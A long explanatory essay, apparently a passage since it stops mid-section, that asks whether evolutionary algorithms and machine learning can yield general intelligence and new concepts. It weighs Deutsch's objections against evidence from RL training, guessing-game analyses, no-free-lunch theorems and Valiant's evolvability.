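# Can Evolutionary Search and Machine Learning Produce General Intelligence and Abstract Concepts?

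## Evolutionary search, machine learning and abstract concepts

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that searches for good designs by imitating natural selection. It keeps a population of candidates, varies them, scores them and breeds from the better ones. Machine learning is the broader practice of having a program improve from data or experience, so that nobody has to write out its behaviour by hand. Engineers use both to get designs that they could not work out directly. The open question is how far the methods go, and in particular whether they can produce general intelligence: the ability to learn and solve a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, with human ability as the usual yardstick. (The AI researcher François Chollet's definition, which turns on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, is close to this.)

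Evolutionary algorithms have bred simulated creatures that walk. Critics deny that evolution or training can produce a thinker in the same way, because thinking involves new ideas and a search needs a target specified in advance. The physicist David Deutsch (2019) concludes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that creating general intelligence means no longer training programs to meet a testable objective. Proponents reply that natural evolution did produce thinkers, and that recent systems built on learning and search already reason abstractly. Some pioneers of evolved robots would have rejected the question. In *Artificial Evolution*, Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) found the traditional focus on abstract problem solving far too restrictive and were content to call insects intelligent.

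### How an evolutionary algorithm works

One example is a robot that Husbands and colleagues built at the University of Sussex. It was a cylinder with a camera, hanging from an overhead frame, and its task was to move around using vision.

The experimenter first chooses a way to encode any possible design as a string of symbols. At Sussex, one string of bits specified which parts of the camera image the robot would use. It encoded three circular patches, each with three eight-bit numbers for its size and position, for a total of 72 bits. A second string, of variable length, described the small neural network that turned the brightness of those patches into motor commands. Once the encoding is chosen, the program generates a population of random strings.

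The program next scores each candidate using a rule called a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) offers the obvious one for a legged robot, which is how far it walks before it falls. The program then selects parents in pairs, and candidates with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. Crossover swaps sections of the two parents' strings to make offspring, and mutation changes a few single symbols at random. The offspring replace the old population and the cycle starts again. This standard type of search, with strings and crossover, is called a genetic algorithm.

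Each trial returns only a score. The algorithm gets no information about why one robot did better than another, or which of its 72 bits were responsible.

Some experiments use no fitness function. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that compete for memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves successfully persist. This is closer to natural evolution, which matters to the dispute because our ancestors were not scored on their concepts either.

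### What feedback the other methods receive

Most current machine learning trains neural networks, which are webs of simple arithmetic units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, or weights. Gradient descent is the standard way to adjust them. The program runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. Calculus then gives, for each weight separately, the slope of the error: whether a small increase in that weight would make things better or worse, and by how much. Every weight moves a little in the helpful direction:

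new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

An evolutionary algorithm gets one number per candidate, while gradient descent gets one number per weight, and large networks have billions of weights. But gradient descent requires the error to change smoothly as the weights change, or there is no slope to follow. A fitness function doesn't have to be smooth, so it can use anything a program can measure, including whether a simulated robot fell over.

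A language model is a network that learns by gradient descent to predict text. For each position in a passage, it assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If that probability was 1%, the error is 4.6; at 10%, it is 2.3. The error at each word therefore falls as the prediction improves, even while the model is still mostly wrong, and the correct answers are already in the text.

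Reinforcement learning gives the system much less information. The system tries something and receives a reward, but it isn't shown what it should have done instead. Developers now commonly apply this method to language models that have already learned to predict text. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, a verifier (a program that checks solutions automatically) marks each one, often just as right or wrong, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. Gradient descent still adjusts the weights, but the direction depends entirely on differences between the attempts' marks. If every attempt fails, there are no differences, so the weights don't change.

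### The hidden string

A guessing game shows how much the feedback matters. Someone hides a string of 100 bits, and a search has to find it by submitting guesses.

Suppose first that each guess earns a count of how many bits are right. About the simplest evolutionary search possible is the one that Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, analyse. It has a population of one and no crossover:

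1. Start from a random string.
2. Copy it, flipping each bit with probability 1/100. Keep the copy if it scores at least as well as the original, and repeat.

A random start has about 50 bits wrong. With *s* bits wrong out of *n*, the chance that a copy corrects one wrong bit and leaves everything else alone is roughly *s*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses this estimate to prove that the search is fast. At the start nearly one copy in five is an improvement of this kind. Progress slows as the errors run out, and the last wrong bit alone takes about 270 trials. For the whole search, *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives the expected number of trials as

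*en* ln *n* − 1.89*n* + smaller terms,

which for 100 bits comes to about 1,070.

Now suppose the algorithm learns only whether each guess is right or wrong. There are 2^100 possible strings, about 1.3 × 10^30. Every wrong string scores the same, so the algorithm keeps every copy it makes and drifts at random. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) gives the proof that no method can beat guessing without repetition, which takes (2^100 + 1)/2 trials on average, or about 6 × 10^29. At a billion guesses a second, that would take about 20 trillion years. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) notes that this limit applies to both hill-climbers and evolutionary algorithms.

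The two games have the same number of possible strings but differ in partial credit, a score that rises as a guess gets closer. With partial credit, the search can keep each small gain and build on it.

Richer feedback helps even more. Doerr also treats a version in which each position carries a different weight (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so the total reveals exactly which bits are right. Two guesses are then enough, because the second can flip every bit the first got wrong. Gradient descent has something of this advantage, since it gets a separate signal for each parameter, though only about the effect of a small change. Mutation and selection make poor use of the feedback they get. By Doerr's information-counting argument, a perfect strategist in the counting game would still need at least about 15 guesses, but that is far fewer than the 1,070 that mutation and selection need.

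Partial credit can also lead a search away from the solution. Hwang and colleagues cite scoring rules that theorists designed to make the simple algorithm take on the order of *n* to the power *n* trials. For 100 bits that is around 10^200, far more than trying every string in turn would take. Practical cases are less extreme. Lehman and colleagues describe how a search for creatures that could move produced tall ones that fell over.

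### The same problem in real training runs

The right-or-wrong game resembles reinforcement learning on a problem that is too hard. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, records a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The model could not do the task at all, so every attempt in every group was wrong and there was nothing to learn from.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied how to train a model that never earns a reward. They gave a small language model a map with ten branches of ten points each and asked for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The model never succeeded, and neither plain reinforcement learning nor three more elaborate methods meant to cope with scarce rewards helped. Mixing in easier maps, with five branches of five points, did work. Other easier maps taught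 the model habits that were no use on the hard ones. With two-branch maps it learned to check two branches and stop, and with two-point paths it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections.

A different remedy is to score the parts of an answer. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used programming puzzles in a notation they invented, so that no model could have seen them before. The starting model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and training it with pass-or-fail rewards didn't help. The researchers then rewarded it for the share of test cases each program passed. The model improved at first but soon levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. Still, this partial credit had made occasional lucky successes possible, which was enough for pass-or-fail rewards to work. When the researchers switched back to them, the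 success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

These results are evidence that trial-and-error training can sometimes teach a model something it could not do before. The training here depended on someone who already understood the problem well enough to supply test cases or easier versions of it.

### What would score half a concept?

A fitness function can reward partial progress towards walking. A creature that drags itself twenty centimetres scores higher than one that twitches on the spot, long before anything resembling a gait evolves.

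It is much less clear how to score a half-formed concept. Someone developing the idea of entropy or of a gene may have no results to show until most of the idea is worked out. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call one form of this difficulty the verifier gap and distinguish it from delay. A drug candidate may need years of trials, but we already know what would count as success. With a new concept, the problems that would show its value may be impossible to state until the concept exists.

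Cao and Yang do propose a measure of when a concept earns its place. Take a family of tasks and add up the lengths of the shortest solutions that a search can find within a fixed budget. Now add the concept to the language in which the solutions are written. It pays its way if

length of the concept's definition + total length of the solutions with it < total length of the solutions without it,

and if some tasks that were out of reach within the budget come within reach. "Number" passes easily, since it shortens the description of any collection of things. A program can compute a score like this, so the demand for partial credit is not hopeless on its face. But somebody has to choose the family of tasks beforehand, and a concept whose value lies in tasks that nobody has thought of yet will score badly. Whether half-finished versions of a concept would shorten anything is a further question,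 which the formula leaves open.

Readers of Deutsch had much the same argument in an online discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. One commenter held that a program could check proposed explanations of dark matter against existing data without a human judge. Another answered that a genetic algorithm needs a measure, at each step, of which proposals are closer to working, and that nobody knows how to provide one. Both points seem right. Data can eliminate a bad explanation, but a search also needs to rank the failures. Nobody has shown that explanations can't be ranked this way, but there is no good general method for doing it.

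### Three meanings of "abstract concept"

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "concept". Broadly, an abstract concept is a representation that applies across cases with different surface features and can combine with others to handle new cases. People who say that a machine has one may mean any of three abilities.

- **Transfer** is applying a rule to cases that look different from those in which the system learned it.
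- **Combination** is putting known rules together to meet a case that none of them covers alone.
- **Invention** is proposing an explanatory idea that the system was never given.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics test based on a similar division, taken from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's work on creativity. To test a mild form of transfer, a model was trained to count rectangles inside an octagon and then given a twelve-sided figure. To test combination, it was trained separately to find common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, and then had to find a common divisor of two polynomials. The hardest items needed a change of approach, such as counting too many cases and subtracting the excess, when listing cases one by one had worked in training. Training helped a good deal with problems like the larger figures, only a little with combination,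 and hardly at all with the change of approach. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but they do show that training can improve one of these abilities much more than another. In the programming puzzles later that year, Sun and colleagues got solid gains on combined skills, but models still did worst on problems that needed an unfamiliar approach.

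A network can do well on new tasks and still fail to combine the rules it has learned. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) re-examined a type of small network that other researchers had offered as proof that statistical learning suffices for systematic thought. The network is given 14 examples from an invented miniature language and must work out what new expressions mean. It got 95.2% of them right. However, 178 of the 200 test languages used sets of rule forms that had already occurred together in training, so mostly only the symbols were new. When the researchers chained two rules, the network could answer each part correctly and still get the whole wrong. A large language model might do better than these small, specialised networks, but the result is still a good reason to test combination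 directly instead of inferring it from success at transfer.

Evidence of invention is harder to find than either. Solving even the hardest *OMEGA* items requires only an unfamiliar route to an answer the examiners already have, which is far less than a new explanation. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes testing for creativity that changes the terms of a field as an open and potentially unsolvable problem. An ordinary test compares answers with a key, so whoever wrote the key would need to have had the new idea already.

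## Arguments that search cannot create new ideas

*Creative blocks* (2012) sets out Deutsch's objection to evolving a thinker, which starts from much the same difficulty as the one with the answer key. In the version of the essay that the Oxford Martin School published, Deutsch writes that artificial general intelligence must be possible because of a deep property of the laws of physics, called universality. Universality means that a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as anyone likes, and a brain is a physical object. But Deutsch rejects the usual way of getting programs to do things, including evolutionary algorithms, as a route to general intelligence.

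### Deutsch's case

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Programmers work from a specification, which states what outputs would be acceptable. Nobody can specify a new explanation in this way without already having it.
2. An evolutionary algorithm needs an automatic test instead. The obvious test of general intelligence is Alan Turing's, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a program and a person and tries to tell which is which. A program can't do the judging unless it already has general intelligence.
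3. Evolved robots that walk are no counterexample, because their knowledge of walking may have come from the programmer.
4. So neither specifications nor automatic tests will produce a program that creates explanations. Somebody has to understand how creativity works first, and after that the programming should be fairly easy.

Deutsch's example of a specification is a list of acceptable explanations for dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. If physicists gave the programmers this list and the program later printed one of the explanations, the program would not have discovered anything.

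### Specifying an explanation without having it

That is true of a list, but a specification doesn't have to be a list. A programmer can write the complete specification "Find a whole number between 1 and 8,051 that divides 8,051 exactly" without knowing that 83 is an answer. In the discussion of Deutsch on the forum LessWrong, the commenter who wanted a program to check explanations of dark matter was proposing this kind of specification.

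An explanation of dark matter is harder to find by search than a method of division, because a good explanation must do more than fit the data. The claim that invisible matter sits wherever the observations require it fits every observation without explaining any. Deutsch's standard is that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that if its details are changed, it no longer accounts for what it was meant to explain. Nobody has turned that standard into a test that a computer can run.

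The best-known attempt at a general test is Solomonoff induction, which the same commenter brought up and which favors simpler hypotheses. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the data. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of about 2^−*n*, so a hypothesis ten bits shorter than its rival starts with about a thousand times the weight. Programs that contradict the data are discarded, and the predictions of the rest are combined according to their weights. No computer can carry out the full procedure. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) argues that it is also unsound, because nobody can construct suitable starting weights beforehand.

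Deutsch has a separate objection to any method that extrapolates from experience. The calendar showed a year beginning with "19" on thousands of consecutive days, yet Deutsch was not surprised when the year changed to one beginning with "20". The commenter replied that a learner shown all the years from 1900 to 1999 could work out how digits roll over, and that anyone who has been taught arithmetic knows far more than the calendars alone would show. Someone else pointed out that more observations would not help. Reading the calendar every second instead of once a day would supply 86,400 times as many, and the prediction for 1 January 2000 would be just as wrong.

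I think both are right, and together they weaken Deutsch's example, because other kinds of experience help where more of the same kind does not, and a machine could have those other kinds too.

### Judges that are only partly right

The claim about the Turing test has a different problem. A search needs some indication of which candidates are better, and a judge can provide that without being able to do the task. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no program can answer correctly in every case, but someone could still try to evolve a fairly good predictor. A crude judge could run each test program for a million steps. If the program stops, every predictor that answered "forever" was wrong. If it is still running, that is only weak evidence that it will never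 stop, but over many test programs the scores still separate better predictors from worse ones.

Even a poor judge can be useful if its mistakes are independent. If a judge picks the better of two candidates only 60% of the time, the majority of 101 such judgments will be right about 98% of the time. But if the judge has a consistent weakness, asking again doesn't help, and the search will favor candidates that exploit the weakness. Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot of the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks back into questions. Some users kept confiding in it after they learned it was a program. A search that used those users' judgments as its fitness function would have favored chatbots that were better at evasion.

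The same commenter suggested that the candidates could test each other. Halting predictors could compete to write programs that fool their rivals, so the problems would get harder as the predictors improved. This would supply new tests, and anyone could still run the programs as an outside check. Conversation has no such check, so two chatbots could become expert at fooling each other in ways that have nothing to do with thinking.

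Natural evolution produced people without any judge of intelligence, as Deutsch accepts, so the premise can only be about engineers who select for intelligence directly. Even they have found a way to avoid relying on the Turing test. A language model learns to converse by predicting text, with partial credit at every word and no one judging its conversation. Deutsch could write in 2011 that chatbots had got no better than Eliza at seeming to think, which is plainly no longer true. But people who could already think wrote the text it learns from, which again raises the question of where the knowledge came from.

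### Who worked out how to walk?

Deutsch raises that question with a story about a graduate student who wants to build a better walking robot. The student designs the legs, joints, motors and sensors, borrowing from earlier robots and from animals, and then writes the software. Veering by ten degrees is much like veering by twenty, so the student writes one subroutine that covers every angle, and does the same for other recurring jobs. Together, the subroutines form a small language for describing walking. "Walk forwards and stop if you hit an obstacle" is a short program in that language, but would be a very long one in the computer's elementary instructions.

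The evolutionary algorithm starts only now, from a simple first program in that language. After thousands of rounds, the robot walks well. Deutsch suspects that the important discoveries came earlier, because the subroutines already contain general truths about geometry and mechanics. Even the student cannot say how much the subroutines contributed. Deutsch adds that these programs tend to stop improving once they reach their goal, as one would expect if the student had supplied the knowledge. He concedes that this proves little, since natural evolution gets stuck too.

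To settle the matter, Deutsch proposes removing the student:

1. Take a robot that is already in use for some other purpose and happens to be able to walk.
2. Replace the program in its existing microprocessor with random numbers.
3. For mutations, use the kinds of error that such processors make anyway, as often as desired.
4. Simulate as many generations as desired. If the robot ever walks better than it originally did, Deutsch is mistaken. If it goes on improving after that, Deutsch is "very much mistaken".

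Success would be strong evidence against Deutsch, but failure would be hard to interpret. Almost every string of random numbers is a useless program, so nearly all the candidates would score zero and the search would drift, as in the right-or-wrong guessing game. That would confirm that evolution needs a representation in which small changes have small effects, but it wouldn't show whether evolution can create knowledge once it has such a representation.

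Natural evolution eventually had its own language, the genetic code. Deutsch points out that this code itself evolved, and that nobody understands why a code that evolved to describe bacteria could also describe dinosaurs. The experiment in effect requires artificial evolution to find its own language too. That is a fair requirement for a full replica of natural evolution, but it is a lot to ask before crediting a search with discovering anything.

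Supplying a language is also different from supplying an answer. In the guessing game with partial credit, the scorer has the hidden string, so the search only copies what somebody already knew. A program that measures how far a robot walks contains no gait to copy. The simulated physics determines which gaits work, and the winner may surprise the student as much as anyone. The student's contribution is real, and practitioners usually spend a lot of time adjusting an evolutionary algorithm before it works, but that contribution need not account for everything the robot ends up with.

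Simon Colton's mathematical program HR, from the late 1990s, is a useful comparison with the robot. It combined existing definitions in number theory into new ones and looked for conjectures about them. It came up with the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their own divisors, such as nine, which has three. Colton was not a number theorist and had not given HR the definition. Two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990, but the idea was new to the program and to Colton. Colton had, however, written the rules for combining definitions and the measures of which results were interesting. If those count as the real discovery, then the same is true of every program that a person writes, and no result could ever count against Deutsch.

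Deutsch has since accepted one possible test of general intelligence. According to The Decoder, in *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence. The choice of problem matters because Deutsch holds that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, whereas a chatbot turns prompts into output. The test is demanding, but it is clearer than the one with the robot because nobody has a theory of quantum gravity that a programmer could have hidden in the code. The explanation would need checking against records of the work, since a program might also produce a plausible explanation afterwards.

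### "Creativity is just search"

The LessWrong commenter who wanted to automate dark matter research based the proposal on the view that creativity is just search, made efficient by experience with similar problems. Beginners at chess consider many moves, most of them terrible, while grandmasters rely more on memory.

Others found this true but unhelpful. One compared it to saying that dark matter is "just physics". Another said that sculpture is a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms, but knowing this doesn't help a sculptor. The size of the search space supports their objection. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10^1477 texts of 1,000 characters, compared with 10^30 strings in the guessing game. One of those texts is a short statement of what dark matter is, but generating texts and checking them would never reach it.

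Whether search can create new ideas therefore depends on what guides it. The commenter proposed past experience, because no search method is better than the others across all possible problems (a family of results called the no-free-lunch theorems). That seems the right place to look, but in 2012 it was only a research programme, since nobody knew how to give a search useful experience of explanations. Language models have since been trained on a great many explanations, and testing is needed to find out how far this takes them beyond their training text.

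### Campbell's theory of creative thought

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all creative thought is a search of this kind. In his theory, thinking needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting among the variants, and a way of keeping the ones selected. The variation is "blind", meaning the thinker doesn't know beforehand which variant will work.

Nielson and Elton explain that a blind search can be random, but it can also be a systematic sweep through every possibility or a search narrowed by a rule of thumb. They give Campbell's example of a paramecium, a single-celled organism, that bumps into an obstacle. It tries one direction after another until it finds a clear one, then keeps going that way until something blocks it again. This process involves variation and selection, but no reproduction or inheritance.

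One objection is that people don't think by blind trial and error, as a paramecium explores its surroundings. An experienced engineer goes almost straight to a sensible design. Campbell answered that such shortcuts are themselves knowledge, produced by earlier rounds of variation and selection. One such process can guide another. Evolution gives a brain good habits of guessing, and the brain's guesses then go through their own selection.

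Nielson and Elton apply the scheme to machine learning and count most AI methods, including gradient descent, as cases of variation and selection. This is a very broad use of the idea, because gradient descent calculates its next step rather than trying out alternatives and discarding the worse ones. If variants may arise "by any means", as their version allows, the theory excludes very little.

They do find some exceptions, which is to their credit. One is fitting a straight line to data. A program can do it by gradient descent, improving a trial line step by step, but there is also a formula for the slope of the best line:

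slope = Σ(*x* − mean *x*)(*y* − mean *y*) / Σ(*x* − mean *x*)²

The formula gives the answer in one calculation, without trying any lines. Nielson and Elton conclude that Campbell may have been wrong to think that variation and selection are the only source of knowledge. They add that the exact method is impractical for large problems, so people improve an approximate answer instead. Nobody has such a formula for new explanations, so Campbell may still be right about them.

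Deutsch agrees with much of this. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he regards scientific theories as bold conjectures, which evidence can test but cannot supply. He thinks knowledge grows when people guess and then criticise their guesses, and he compares this with variation and selection in nature. In *Ceilings and Horizons*, the blogger adilzeshan picks out one difference from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*: genes vary at random, while people vary their ideas creatively.

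The disagreement is therefore narrower than whether search can create new ideas. Part of it is about what varies. The student's algorithm varies programs in a fixed language, while a scientist may also change the language, as physicists did when they began to speak of fields. The rest is about how the variants are criticised. A fitness function stays the same throughout a run, but people's criticisms are themselves guesses, and a scientist can decide halfway through that the standard was wrong. A search that revised its own language and standards would meet both objections. Saying that this revision must be "creative" does not explain how it happens, whereas Campbell at least offers an explanation.

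### Uses that nobody listed

Many researchers doubt present methods, for various reasons. In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question was about scaling, so the result doesn't show how many would agree with Deutsch about search in general. The survey also predates the models of 2026.

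*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, 2022) makes the more sweeping argument that general intelligence depends on noticing what things can be used for. A screwdriver can also open paint tins, prop up windows and scrape putty. No one can list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what else is around and what somebody wants. The paper concludes that an algorithm, unlike an organism, cannot find new uses outside the space of possibilities its programmer defined.

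The weak point is the inference that if nobody can list the uses, no algorithm can find them. A finite vocabulary and grammar can generate an unlimited number of English sentences, even though no dictionary lists them. A program can likewise build descriptions of uses that its author never considered. Searches also find, by accident, uses that no one described. The tall simulated creatures that Lehman and colleagues discuss moved by falling over, which nobody had listed as a way to travel.

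Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could correctly answer that the simulator's physics still fixed everything a creature could do, but a robot in the real world is not confined in this way. Its program fixes which motor commands it can send, but the effects of those commands depend on the physical world. Their argument still leaves the harder problem of how a machine would recognize that an accident is useful for a purpose other than the one it was pursuing.

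### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further than any of these critics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that machines with human-level intelligence are impossible for mathematical reasons. They say human intelligence depends on the brain and nervous system, a complex system. Such systems keep changing their behaviour without settling into a fixed pattern, so no mathematical model can describe them well enough for a computer to reproduce them. On their view, evolving a mind artificially would not avoid this problem, because the process that produced human minds was just as complex.

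The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can often build something without first having a model of it that already does the job. Nielson and Elton observe that nobody knows how to write a really good face-recognition program by hand, yet deep learning produces one. The engineers have no mathematical model of how people recognise faces, but they do have examples, a measure of error and a method for reducing it. Natural selection also produced brains without a model of one.

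Landgrebe and Smith might say that recognising faces is a narrow task and general intelligence is not. But that claim needs a separate argument about which tasks can be learned without a model. Deutsch disagrees with them on this point. If a computer can simulate any physical object, some program can do what a brain does, however complex the brain is. This universality guarantees that the program exists, but it doesn't help anyone find it.

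### Abduction and Einstein's jump

A different argument starts from the kinds of inference a machine can make. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three, and illustrated them with a bag of beans:

- **Deduction** goes from a rule and a case to a result. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white.
- **Induction** goes from cases and results to a rule. These beans are from this bag and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are white.
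- **Abduction** goes from a rule and a result to a case that would explain it. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white, so perhaps they came from this bag.

Erik Larson, a computer scientist, argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that ordinary thinking depends on abduction, that machine learning is a form of induction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction. He concludes that progress on today's methods brings general intelligence no closer.

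This claim is too strong if it covers all abduction. Diagnostic programs have long inferred diseases from symptoms, which is the same step as inferring the bag from the white beans. But these programs choose from explanations that people have given them. The real difficulty is finding explanations that are not already supplied. The most detailed argument about this is in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), where Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks whether a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity.

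Zahavy argues that induction would have given a learning system no reason to look for general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. It requires an object's resistance to being pushed to match its response to gravity, and experiments had confirmed the match to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a slow shift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers explained by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. It might well have added a planet, as the astronomers did, because curved spacetime makes the theory more complicated long before it makes anything simpler.

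Einstein also could not have deduced the new theory, because its starting assumptions were missing. He arrived at the decisive assumption by imagining someone falling off a roof, who would feel no gravity during the fall. Conversely, a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor exactly as they do on Earth. Einstein proposed that being in the accelerating box is physically equivalent to being in a box at rest on Earth. Zahavy calls this embodied simulation, in which a remembered bodily sensation guided the choice of an assumption, and argues that a system trained on text cannot do the same.

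Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the equations, and might even have saved Einstein time. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but gave them up because they wrongly believed that these did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Finding the error took two years, and Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle find such mistakes.

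As a remedy, Zahavy recommends world models such as DeepMind's Genie, which are networks that simulate an environment and let an agent act in it. These are also products of machine learning. If they would supply the missing step, the argument is about training on text and does not support the claim that learning and search can never produce new ideas.

The claim that Einstein had no error signal is also open to doubt. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein was troubled by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, which works through fields. Zahavy agrees that an AI could spot such a contradiction in the literature. A search that scored theories on consistency as well as accuracy would then have had something to improve. It would still have had to find a better theory, and Zahavy is right that finding a fault is much easier than fixing it.

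Other critics question whether new ideas depend on the body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who in 1900 solved a puzzle about the radiation from hot objects by proposing that energy comes in packets proportional to frequency, *E* = *hν*. He did this without imagining falling or any other sensation. They still think language models lack something, because they believe a system will revise its ideas only if its errors have physical consequences for it, and a model whose weights no longer change faces none. It is hard to see why the consequences have to be physical. When a verifier rejects a model's failed attempts and the model tries again, the errors have consequences even though the weights don't change.

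There is a little experimental evidence on the jump. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides it into four steps and tests whether a model can do the first two: abandon its usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out, and then produce a correct one. Several models could do both, which counts against the idea that a language model can only give the most familiar answer. But the experimenters stated the constraints for the models, whereas Einstein had to come up with them.

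## Theorems on what evolution and learning can reach

So far the dispute has depended on words such as "creative" and "explanation", which people use in different ways. Some mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to be more exact by defining a kind of search or learning and proving what it can reach. Most of the proofs are sound, but people dispute whether their assumptions describe natural evolution or real neural networks.

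### No free lunch

The most general of these results, from *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), covers every search that works by trying candidates and learning their scores, including evolutionary algorithms. Wolpert and Macready define a problem as any assignment of scores to a finite set of candidates. The search may use all the scores it has received to choose its next candidate, and trying the same candidate again doesn't count as another try. They proved that every search does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a hill-climber looking for high scores does no better on average than a search that walks downhill or one that picks at random.

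An example with three candidates shows why. Each candidate scores either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible problems. Whichever candidate a search tries first scores 1 in four of them. In the other four, the two remaining candidates take each combination of scores once, so whichever the search tries next scores 1 in two. No rule for choosing candidates can change these totals, because when all eight problems count equally, the scores already known give no information about the rest.

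The same holds for learning from examples. Under the version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), every learner has an expected error of (*k* − 1)/*k* on examples it hasn't seen, where *k* is the number of possible labels. With ten labels that is 90%, the same as guessing.

But an average over all possible problems is almost entirely an average over noise. In the guessing game with partial credit, each of the 2^100 strings had a score from 0 to 100. There are 101^(2^100) ways to assign such scores, and only 2^100 of them count correct bits. Nearly all the rest are noise, in which the neighbours of a good string are no better than any other strings.

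*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the world's problems have structure that random data almost always lacks. It measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The chance that a random string can be shortened by 21 bits or more is less than one in a million, but real datasets compress a great deal.

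Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even on data unlike the kind they were designed for. They rearranged tables of figures, such as airline delays, as images and gave them to vision networks, which still fitted the correct labels better than random labels. The language model GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to simpler number sequences, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

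A learner's inductive bias is its built-in preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Wolpert and Macready show that a search algorithm's performance likewise depends on how closely it matches the problems it actually encounters. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore can't show that evolution or machine learning will fail to produce intelligence, and if it could, it would rule out human learning too.

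The theorem supports the critics on one point, which is that anyone who explains a search's success has to explain where its fit with the world came from. Deutsch asked the same question about the walking robot. Goldblum and colleagues attribute much of this fit to a general preference for simplicity, which no one has to tailor to each task. That seems right for the data they studied, but it may not be enough for new theories, since curved spacetime looked like a more complicated explanation of Mercury's orbit than an extra planet. The review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes large trained models as approximations to Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that favours shorter programs, but adds that they are still far from matching it.

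The theorem has an exception. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready extended their framework to players that improve by competing with one another to produce a champion, and showed that some methods then do beat others, even averaged over all possible games. The LessWrong proposal to let halting predictors test each other was of this general kind, but their result doesn't show that such a contest would produce anything intelligent.

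### Valiant's definition of evolvability

No free lunch treats all searches alike, so it can't identify anything that evolution in particular finds hard. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a theory that can. An organism meets many situations, each of which a string of *n* bits describes (warm or cold, wet or dry and so on). In each one the best response is either +1, to act, or −1, to do nothing. Write *f*(*x*) for the best response in situation *x*, and *r*(*x*) for the response that the organism's genome produces. Then

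performance = average of *f*(*x*) × *r*(*x*),

where common situations count for more than rare ones. This is the share of right responses minus the share of wrong ones. It equals 1 for a perfect organism and 0 for one that responds at random.

An evolutionary algorithm in this theory, as *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) defines it, consists of a set of functions that genomes can encode and a random procedure for mutating one into another. A generation runs as follows:

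1. The procedure produces a limited number of mutants.
2. Each mutant meets a limited number of situations, which gives an estimate of its performance.
3. If any mutants beat the parent by more than a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise one that is about as good as the parent does.

A class of functions is evolvable if some such algorithm, with high probability, gets close to perfect performance on every function in the class. The numbers of mutants, situations and generations it needs must also grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. For 50 bits, *n*³ is 125,000, while 2^*n* is about 10^15.

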